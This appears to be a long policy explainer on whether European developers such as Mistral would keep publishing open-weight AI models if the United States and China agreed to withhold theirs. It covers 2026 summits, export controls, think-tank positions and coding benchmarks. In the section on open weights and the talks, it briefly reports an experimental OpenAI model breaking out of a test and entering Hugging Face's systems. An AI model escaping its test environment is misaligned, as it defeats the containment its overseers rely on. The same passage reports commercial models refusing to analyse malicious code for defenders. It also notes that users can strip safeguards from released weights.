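# Could Europe keep releasing open-weight AI models that the United States and China agreed to withhold?

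## The scenario, and where US–China talks on AI stand

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish models this way in China, and OpenAI and Google publish some of theirs this way in the United States. The best-known European developer is the French company Mistral, which makes Mistral Large 4. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Many people loosely call open-weight models "open source", but *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) points out that their developers seldom publish the training data or code.

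In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on the risks of AI, and some analysts want the talks to cover open-weight models. A release limit would be an agreement between the two countries not to publish the weights of models above a stated level. Under such a limit, European developers might keep publishing such models, or developers from elsewhere might publish them in Europe. The two governments had not agreed on a release limit by early December 2026, so what Europe would do under one has to be inferred from present facts about its companies, its laws and its dependence on the two countries.

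### Why publication is final

A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request, close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards by modifying the model. In a June 2026 article for The Wire China, Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper cite research in which people with small computing budgets and varying expertise improved open models and directed them toward harmful uses in biology and cyberattacks.

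Supporters of open weights concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Thirty-two companies and industry groups said so in a July 2026 joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Xinhua summarised in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). National borders also do little to stop released models from spreading. China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, yet Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

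The strongest open-weight model available to everyone is the strongest one anyone has published, so a release from a third country can weaken an agreement between two. Emissions cuts are different, because when two large polluters cut theirs, the air is cleaner whatever other countries do. Suppose models are scored on a single scale, and the best American, Chinese and European open models score 100, 98 and 85. If the United States and China agree to a limit of 90, the best open model available scores 90, and Europe makes no difference. If a European developer later publishes a model that scores 95, the maximum rises to 95, and the two countries get half the reduction they wanted from restricting their own industries.

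A limit's release threshold is the level at which it starts to apply. The parties could state it as a capability or as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A covered model is one at or above that threshold, wherever it was made. The European question matters in practice only if Europe can produce or host covered models, so much depends on the threshold and on capability lag, the time by which one group of models trails another on the same tests. Loke and Casper estimate that open models trail the most capable closed models by a few months.

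Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a version of the third-country argument to Hall in September. He said that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious actors elsewhere. He was describing a world where China keeps publishing. If a US–China limit stopped that, the same objection would apply to whichever country had the next-best developers.

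### Forms of limit and kinds of haven

The loosest limit would be parallel voluntary restraint. American and Chinese developers would withhold their strongest models' weights, each side for its own reasons, and the two governments might announce this together. The 2024 declaration by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons is a precedent. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, stress that neither country made its own adherence depend on the other's. Under such restraint, a European developer that published a model of the kind being withheld would not break anyone's rules.

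A shared release threshold would be more definite. The two governments would agree on it, and each would use its own means to discourage the publication of models above it. Third countries could adopt the threshold, and could also be judged against it. The choice of measure would matter a good deal because anyone can count the parameters in a published file and test what the model can do, but outsiders usually have to estimate training compute.

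A binding ban would be the strictest option. Both governments would outlaw the release of covered models and punish developers who broke the law. A ban would also give both governments the strongest motive to press everyone else to withhold these models, since each would have given up something valuable on the understanding that they would stay off the internet.

Here, a haven is a place from which someone still publishes covered models. Most obviously, a European company could train a covered model and post the weights. Developers could also move staff, money or a legal headquarters from the United States or China to a European country in order to publish from there. China already watches for such moves. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported for Reuters that China had opened investigations into Manus and other AI startups that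 had moved abroad, to find out whether they had broken export control laws. An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Finally, someone could host copies of a file that somebody else published or leaked. Hosting requires storage and bandwidth but no research ability, so a country with no AI industry could do it.

A one-off release of a covered model also differs from a sustained haven, where publishers release stronger models year after year. A single release would make a given level of capability permanently available to everyone, but only a sustained haven would keep raising that level while the United States and China withheld such models.

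### The 2026 summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. They also report that China's foreign ministry confirmed an agreement on 19 May to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. Loke and Casper say American media listed the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among the summit's three AI topics, though neither government confirmed this. That reported topic is the closest any of the year's summits came, on the public record, to the subject of open weights.

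In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the contact as the countries' first dialogue on AI. Trump then received Xi in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also announced a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to far more powerful future systems.

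*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. American officials quickly stressed the limits of the agreement. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On the morning of the summit, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

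The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but this was not clearly the start of a release limit. He also said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

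The only specific commitment concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

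The year's summits produced a dialogue, a channel for incidents and a principle about military decisions, but no release limit in any of the three forms. Relations over technology remained tense more generally. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

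### What each power has restricted on its own

Both governments have meanwhile acted alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including European customers.

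Washington lifted the controls on Fable once new safeguards were in place. In mid-July it still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Both models are closed, so the order is not a precedent for banning the publication of weights, but it shows that the US government will use export law against a single AI model and can do so within days of a release. The order worked only because Anthropic still held the weights. If the company had posted Fable for download on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late.

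The restrictions China is considering would affect open weights more directly. In June and early July, officials led by the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two of Potkin's sources said the discussion covered both open and closed models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Potkin also cited a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts as a hint of how the limits might work. The participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either no public release or domestic use only for the most sensitive frontier models.

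The draft Beijing published on 16 October was milder. In it, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models on servers abroad, but not access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also sets thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV listed them as training compute above 10^26 FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten.

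Under the draft, open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted more or less on filing, a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. The spokesperson justified the stricter items, such as a ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code, partly by the danger that non-state actors might obtain the technology, which also worried Bessent in May.

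Companies had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered transfers and obtained rights to open-source release and overseas licensing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download while the catalogue was still a draft. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have followed by early December.

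For now, then, Beijing is building a licensing system that grants licences automatically. If China ever wanted to honour a release limit, it could stop granting automatic licences to models above its own thresholds, which would require little new law. The draft thresholds also show why the choice of measure matters for Europe, since a European model could pass 10^26 FLOP without coming near the global top ten, and a well-designed one could reach the top ten on less compute.

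### Whether open weights belong in the talks

Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually good place for the two powers to start, mainly because compliance is easier to verify. Most AI agreements would require each side to trust the other's reports about systems it cannot see, but researchers anywhere can inspect a published model and check it against a standard. The risks also cross borders easily, and both governments want a healthy supply of open models, which a serious incident could turn the public against. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group first, then shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later "red lines" for both open and closed models.

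The verification argument is sound, but it supports standards more than a ban. Inspection reveals a model's flaws after publication, when nobody can recall the model. Detecting a breach of a release limit doesn't require inspection, because publishing is public and the other side would soon notice.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, argue that the United States should not use the talks to press China to restrict open models. They say that nearly all Chinese models are open and that Chinese companies spread their technology at home and abroad by releasing it openly, so Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back a competitor. They also reject a trade in which Washington allows China access to better chips and China restricts its open models in return. They want experts from the two countries to exchange testing methods and safety techniques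 regularly, without bargaining.

The two positions partly overlap. MacCarthy and Schonander welcome joint work on making open models more secure, and they accept that the dialogue might include release restrictions once the parties have built some trust. Loke and Casper do not ask for a treaty at the outset. The two pairs disagree about whether the experts should work toward common rules or only learn from each other. Judging by the 2026 summits, the governments are closer to the Brookings view.

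MacCarthy and Schonander's other objection, that a release limit would contradict American policy, is harder to overcome. The United States places no restrictions on open models, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the Trump administration credited them with "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment. American industry largely agrees. The signatories of the July 2026 statement, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, as a normal technique that lawmakers should not include in new restrictions.

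An incident that summer supports the defenders' argument. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

At a ministerial meeting in Chengdu on 23 July, the day before that statement, all 21 APEC economies, including the United States and China, signed a joint text backing open-source AI built with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The wording leaves room for testing before release, but it still endorses open-source AI. A government that had just signed it would have to explain why it then agreed to withhold its best open models.

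A release limit therefore looks unlikely under present policies. It would most plausibly follow an accident or an attack. Bessent has complained about the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If open models become as capable at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic withheld for that reason, both governments may start to value control more than market share. Even then, Washington could restrict the use of Chinese models at home and leave its own developers free to publish.

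### The conditions the scenario needs

For a European developer to publish what the two powers withhold, five things have to hold together:

1. The United States and China have a release limit in force.
2. A European developer can build a covered model.
3. The law that applies to the developer permits the release.
4. The developer wants to publish, when it could sell access instead.
5. No government stops it, whether a European one or one of the two powers using its leverage, that is, its ability to change another state's conduct by threatening to withhold something that state needs.

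Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is in place and that each of the other four conditions independently has a 50% chance of holding. The probability that all four hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the result is about 41%, so at least one would probably fail even though each is likely to hold. If the limit itself had only a 10% chance, the overall probabilities would be about 0.6% and 4%.

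This calculation assumes the conditions are independent, but several of them share causes. Suppose Europe is equally likely to be in one of two political climates. In the first, it is determined to have its own AI, so governments pay for computing power, lawmakers keep the rules loose, companies are proud to publish their models, and officials resist foreign pressure. Each of the four conditions then has an 80% chance. In the second climate, each has a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that all four hold is about 21%, more than three times the earlier figure.

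Other links between the conditions lower the combined probability. The more capable a European model is, the more reason governments have to stop its release. If the chance that no government intervenes falls from 50% to 20% for a model strong enough to be covered, and the other conditions stay at 50%, the combined probability drops to 2.5%. The threshold affects the same two conditions. A low threshold would cover more European models, but those models would be less alarming and less worth a diplomatic quarrel. If the threshold were high, Europe might have no covered models to publish.

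The first condition is also linked to the fifth. Washington and Beijing would have more reason to sign a limit if they expected Europe to follow it, or believed they could make Europe follow it. A signed limit would therefore be some evidence that a European haven was unlikely, at least if the two governments had considered third countries before signing.

The chain of conditions describes a haven that relies on local developers, and some of the conditions are easier to meet in other kinds of haven. A developer that relocates to Europe brings its capability with it, so the second condition no longer depends on European talent, though the country it left may have laws against the move. A haven that only hosts copies needs just one covered model to have been released or leaked somewhere. A sustained haven is harder to achieve than either, because the conditions must hold for every new generation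 of models, even after the United States and China have had time to respond to the first release.

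## Four answers to whether Europe would become a haven

Hardly anyone has written about what Europe would do if the United States and China withheld their strongest open models, but many people have written about related questions, such as whether Europe should build frontier models (the most capable of their day), whether open weights are too dangerous to publish, and how an agreement between a few countries could hold back the rest. Their views suggest four answers. Europe might keep publishing, have nothing strong enough to matter, yield to American pressure, or decide for itself that such models are too risky to release. Each answer is inferred from a broader view, and some people who hold that view might not accept the inference.

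### Europe keeps publishing

In an essay of 15 October titled "Build or surrender", Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. According to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, Mensch reasons that whoever owns a closed model sets the price, decides which uses to allow and chooses which versions stay available. A customer who has downloaded a model avoids this dependence, because the copy keeps running whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides.

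Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project behind the Firefox browser, draws the same lesson from the American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026) adds that OpenAI was also persuaded to hold back a release that month. Baker concludes that people outside Europe can grant and withdraw access to the best models. Open-weight models are the usual safeguard against losing that access. The Economist, in an article on how countries can depend less on the United States and China, values a credible ability to switch to models that anyone can run if countries lose access to frontier models.

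A release limit would weaken that insurance. European companies and public bodies could keep the American and Chinese models they had already downloaded, but they would get no stronger ones from either country. Anyone who wanted open models as a fallback would then have more reason to want European ones, and that demand could undermine the limit. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, from Kilo, a company that makes AI coding tools, recommends that Europe copy and adapt the strongest open models now, before the supply shrinks. That would preserve access to existing models but would not produce any above the release threshold.

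Defenders of publishing also need to answer the charge that a European release would undo everyone else's restraint. Ion Stoica has doubts about restricting American developers, but he assumes that China keeps publishing. In his interview with Hall, he also questioned whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems, a concern that a release limit would make more pressing.

Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, expects rivals to converge quickly at the frontier because the makers of leading models cannot stop others from free riding on their work. DeepSeek reportedly owed its success in early 2025 to distillation from OpenAI. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so a European developer could in principle keep learning from closed American and Chinese models even after the limit took effect, as long as companies kept selling access to them.

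Baker also disputes the idea that secrecy makes technology safer. Outsiders cannot see the dangers of a closed system, she argues, so they have to trust the brand. She points to Firefox, which Mozilla built with a public process for reporting bugs, volunteers around the world and rewards for people who found flaws. She advises the EU to treat openness as "a security method rather than a security risk". The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla could repair Firefox after its release, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Baker does want projects to look for vulnerabilities and fix them before release, which would help with software flaws but would not stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

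Mistral's recent conduct fits the case for publishing. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. The next day, according to *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026), Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for the negligence of some competitors. Mistral had no plans to slow down, and Mensch called the American laboratories' lead "not extremely large".

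A month later Mistral released Large 4 for download. Mistral says the model has advanced coding and cyber-defence capabilities and that organisations can run it on their own servers (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). A limit prompted by fears about hacking would probably cover much the same skills.

European publishers do not have to be companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A publicly funded consortium has no sales to lose by publishing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

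The argument is stronger on why Europe would want open models than on who would pay for them. Baker calls the financing of frontier training for public benefit "a genuinely open question." Reducing dependence on foreigners is a reason to build European models, but they need not be open. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, wants Europe to have its own models so that spending on AI does not flow to the United States, and closed models would serve that purpose. Finally, Mistral's record is good evidence that it likes to publish, but because publishing breaks no one's rules today, it is only weak evidence that Mistral would publish against the wishes of both the United States and China.

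### Europe is too far behind for its releases to matter

The sceptical case starts with computing power. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, published in The Economist before the Beijing summit in May 2026, puts the two countries' share of the world's frontier computing power at 90 percent and concludes that they alone have "real regulatory clout". The article uses the figure to explain why a bilateral agreement is more likely than a global one. It does not discuss European open-weight models, but it clearly implies that if nobody else can train a frontier model, an agreement between the two countries is enough to keep such models from being released.

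Other estimates are broadly consistent with this one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the EU's share of global AI computing power at 5 to 6 percent and the United States' share at roughly 75 percent. These figures leave about 15 percent for China and 10 percent for everyone else, including the EU. The EU would have over half of that 10 percent, but the United States would have about 14 times as much as the EU. These sums are rough because the sources do not all measure the same thing.

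*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, also has a figure above 90 percent, but it counts the data centres that other organisations use for AI work by operator rather than location. If an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, the chips are in Europe and the operator is American. Europe's share by location may therefore overstate the computing power that Europeans control, which matters if Washington wants to apply pressure.

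The gap will not close quickly. The average wait for a grid connection is three and a half years in Germany and three in Britain, against two in the United States, according to The Economist. It also cites a Carnegie estimate that a nine-month delay harms a data centre's finances almost as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. The Centre for Future Generations says Europe trains many AI researchers but loses its best ones to the United States. It reports fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 European vacancies in advanced AI engineering.

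Some influential Europeans would rather see Europe use AI than build frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is one of them, and *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes her position as the more popular one in EU politics at the moment. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic and wants Europe to build applications on models it buys. If their view shapes public spending, Europe will fall further behind in building frontier models, partly by choice.

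A contributor to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, also thinks Europe cannot credibly compete at the frontier, but proposes "AI latency". The idea comes from nuclear deterrence, where a country can have the means to build a weapon quickly without building one. Europe would maintain the people, industry and institutions to produce a "good enough" model in an emergency, partly by using or training open-weight models. It would have no frontier model in ordinary times, but it would have much of what a developer needs to publish a strong model at short notice. The plan does not require Europe to publish one.

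Bruegel advises Europe to concentrate on applications because nobody can dominate the AI race for long. But if Bruegel is right about how fast rivals catch up, even a modest European effort might come close to the frontier.

A developer with a small share of the world's computing power can still train a covered model if it has enough chips for that model. In the earlier example, the two powers set their limit at 90 on a scale where the best European open model scores 85. Suppose Europe gains 5 points a year. European developers reach a fixed limit after one year, but they never reach it if the two governments raise it by 5 points a year to keep pace with their own closed models. The sceptical answer is therefore much more likely to be right for a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as "among the world's ten best models", than for a fixed amount of training compute.

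A limit that stays above European models would not be an obvious failure either. Europe would keep publishing models that the limit did not cover, so nobody would have cause to object.

### American pressure stops it

A third possibility is that Europe would be able and willing to publish covered models, but Washington would prevent it. This would happen only if Washington had a reason to stop Europe and a way to do it, and Europe gave in.

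If the United States signed an agreement to withhold models, it would have a strong reason to make sure that nobody outside the agreement profited from it. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that if the United States limits its own AI companies, other nations can use the opportunity to catch up or overtake it. The essay cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleships of five naval powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. R Street concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing but avoid enforceable limits.

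R Street's second example is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. This example applies less well because the convention banned development, which a country can hide, while releasing a model openly is a public act.

The June order convinced many Europeans that Washington has the means to act quickly. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an investor's essay written a week later, compares everyone outside the United States and China to tenants with "a landlord who can cut them off". The comparison fits customers of closed models well. A developer such as Mistral trains its own models, so the equivalent threat would be losing access to the chips and data centres it needs to train the next one.

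Kilo offers a precedent for attaching foreign policy conditions to computing power. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the deal required G42 to drop the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE and align with computing infrastructure under American control. Kilo expects a Europe short of computing power to drift toward similar bargains. Such a contract could easily include a promise not to publish covered models. However, G42 wanted the investment, so its case is better evidence of what a willing partner will concede than of what Washington can extract from an unwilling one.

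Two proposals for international control go further, though both have larger aims than a release limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a treaty drafted by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute threshold reported for China's draft export rules, and gathers advanced chips into monitored data centres.

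The MIRI draft also covers states that never sign. If there were credible evidence that any state was developing superintelligence, coalition members could take what the draft calls protective actions against it. Except in emergencies, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Under a treaty like this, a European developer's problems would begin when it trained a large model, well before it had anything to publish.

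*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies less on treaties. They expect great powers to deter one another from seizing dominance through AI, because each could sabotage the others' projects. They also propose a nonproliferation policy to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as existing controls restrict the materials for weapons of mass destruction. Export licences and security features in the chips would help governments track the hardware.

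Both proposals treat chips as the main point of control, which is why people who expect American pressure on Europe usually expect it to come through chips. Neither proposal settles what Washington should do about a European company that publishes model weights, because such a company is neither a state racing toward superintelligence nor a terrorist group. The nonproliferation argument still applies to the company indirectly, since terrorists can also obtain published weights. More modest plans do not target countries outside the agreement. The Economist's May article considers three kinds of cooperation: dialogue, common safety tests whose results stay private, and a formal agreement to share results, probably with inspections or an international umpire. It attaches no penalty for third countries to any of them.

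The prediction fits a sustained haven better than a one-off release. Withholding chips would hamper the training of future models, but a developer that had already finished a covered model could publish it without more chips. To prevent that release, Washington would have to make its threat beforehand, and the developer or its government would have to believe the threat.

### Europe holds back by choice

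The remaining answer is that Europeans would choose to restrict covered models even without American encouragement. They would have to believe that publishing the models carries risks for Europe too, and their institutions would have to be willing to act on that belief.

The Centre for Future Generations makes the fullest case, in a submission on the EU's strategy for open digital technology. It distinguishes open-weight models from ordinary open-source software, where public review generally improves security. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Developers also have no common standard for what is safe to publish, so one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another freely releases a comparable one.

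The Centre would replace this with tiers. Models below certain levels of risk would face few restrictions, and developers of more advanced ones would have to supply progressively stronger evidence that they could contain the dangers. Public AI safety institutes would lead in setting the levels. If a frontier model exceeded them but still had clear research value, the Centre suggests letting only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Researchers could also work with a model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. If Europe adopted such a system, it would have its own release threshold and would need to do little more to match a US–China limit set at about the same level.

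The Centre behind the submission supports open models and wants European governments to buy from European open-weight developers, including Mistral. It worries that one serious misuse could discredit openness altogether, and it points to nuclear power, where accidents changed public acceptance and regulation for decades. By this reasoning, people who value open models have their own interest in withholding the riskiest few.

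Others want Europe to stop competing to build such models. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron, who writes on technology and geopolitics and advises companies and European institutions, argues that Europe should stop chasing the most powerful and potentially dangerous models and concentrate on the most useful ones. He was responding to *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026 in which the EU nearly falls apart because it invested too little in AI. Caudron rejects the scenario's main assumption, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order, so Europe needn't build such systems merely because others might. He does not propose a ban on publication, but if Europe followed his advice, it would have no covered models to publish, more by choice than because it was unable to build them.

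European commentators have also welcomed the general idea of an agreement. Wolf (2026) argues in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* that a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure. If Europeans believed they would benefit, they would have a reason not to weaken the pact. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) asks readers to take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not to let it become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

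Many Europeans might suspect a release limit of doing that, because it would leave the strongest models with a handful of companies in two countries, which would go on selling access to them. Mensch already describes the American safety debate in similar terms. European governments would find it easier to accept a threshold that they had helped to set, or that public safety institutes had tested, than one that Washington and Beijing had already settled between themselves.

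Two British public institutions reacted in opposite ways to the same AI capability. Baker recounts that the National Health Service made its code repositories private by default after Anthropic's Mythos demonstrated how well a model could find vulnerabilities. Days later, the UK's Government Digital Service published guidance that public bodies should keep their code open by default. The episode gives little support to the idea that European officials always prefer caution, but it does not predict how Britain would treat a covered model, because a health service's code matters much less than a frontier model's weights.

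The evidence for voluntary restraint comes mainly from researchers and commentators. European governments have not publicly committed to matching a US–China release limit. Von der Leyen's preference for using AI concerns industry and has no obvious bearing on what Mistral may publish.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the four answers could be true together. Europe could be too far behind today and face American pressure in three years, once it had caught up. American pressure and European caution could also work together. Both would result in no covered model being released, but timing would help to tell them apart. If a European government restricted publication before Washington made any threat, or kept the restriction after the threat had ended, caution would be the better explanation.

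The table turns the disagreement into questions that evidence could answer.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a European developer train a model above the release threshold? | Europe could publish, unless Washington or Europe itself prevents it | Europe is too far behind |
| Would the threshold stay fixed while European models improved? | Being behind would be a temporary obstacle | Being behind could last indefinitely |
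| Could European developers keep improving without new open models from the United States and China? | Europe could become a sustained haven | Europe might manage a one-off release and then fall behind |
| Would comparable capabilities spread anyway, through leaks or distillation? | The case for continuing to publish | The case for restraint, and a stronger American motive to intervene |
| Does European law already obstruct the release of such a model? | Europe holds back by choice | Europe keeps publishing, unless governments pass new rules |
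| Would a European developer publish its best model when it could sell access? | Europe keeps publishing | No haven, though none of the four answers explains why |
| Could European developers train new models without further American chips? | Europe keeps publishing | American pressure could work |
| Would Washington risk a quarrel with its allies over a published model? | American pressure stops it | The decision stays in Europe |
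| Do European governments see the limit as a safety measure more than as protection for American and Chinese companies? | Europe holds back by choice | Europe keeps publishing |

The first question matters most, because the legal, commercial and diplomatic ones hardly arise if no European developer can build a covered model. The question about selling access mainly concerns Mistral, which also keeps some of its models proprietary. If Mistral stopped publishing for commercial reasons, Europe would lose it as a possible haven without any law or threat, although a public consortium like the Swiss one could still release models.

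Some of these answers could change quickly. Another American order like the one in June would probably push European governments toward publishing, because it would confirm what Mensch and Baker say about dependence. A serious attack with an open-weight model would push them the other way and also give Washington a better excuse to press any government that still hesitated.

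## How close European open-weight models come to what a deal would restrict

Europe's strongest open-weight model is about as good at coding as the best Chinese ones, but it is weaker overall and far behind the best closed models. Whether a deal would cover it would depend on what the release threshold measured and how high the United States and China set it.

The model is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026 and released for download on 29 October. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses only a shared group of them plus 4 of 128 specialised groups, called experts. These active parameters total 49 billion, or 52 billion including the layers that handle the model's input and output, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips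 in its own European data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four Nvidia chips.

No other European developer comes close to Mistral. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rated the Large 4 preview the best model from outside the United States and China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant models developed in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain.

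### Coding

Mistral makes its strongest claims about coding. In FrontierCode 2.0, a private test run by the American company Cognition, an AI agent changes a software project and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent completes programming tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The table also includes the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, which covers finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws.

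| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Chinese open models | American open models | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%, GLM-5.3 17.8%, Kimi K3 17.3% | Beam 1.0 2.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | GLM-5.3 40%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 31%, Kimi K3 21% | Muse Spark Open 6%, Beam 1.0 3% | Claude Mythos 5.1 60.9% |
| Cyber Index | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, GLM-5.3 Flash 50%, Kimi K3 41%, GLM-5.3 36% | Beam 1.0 34% | Refusals distort the comparison |

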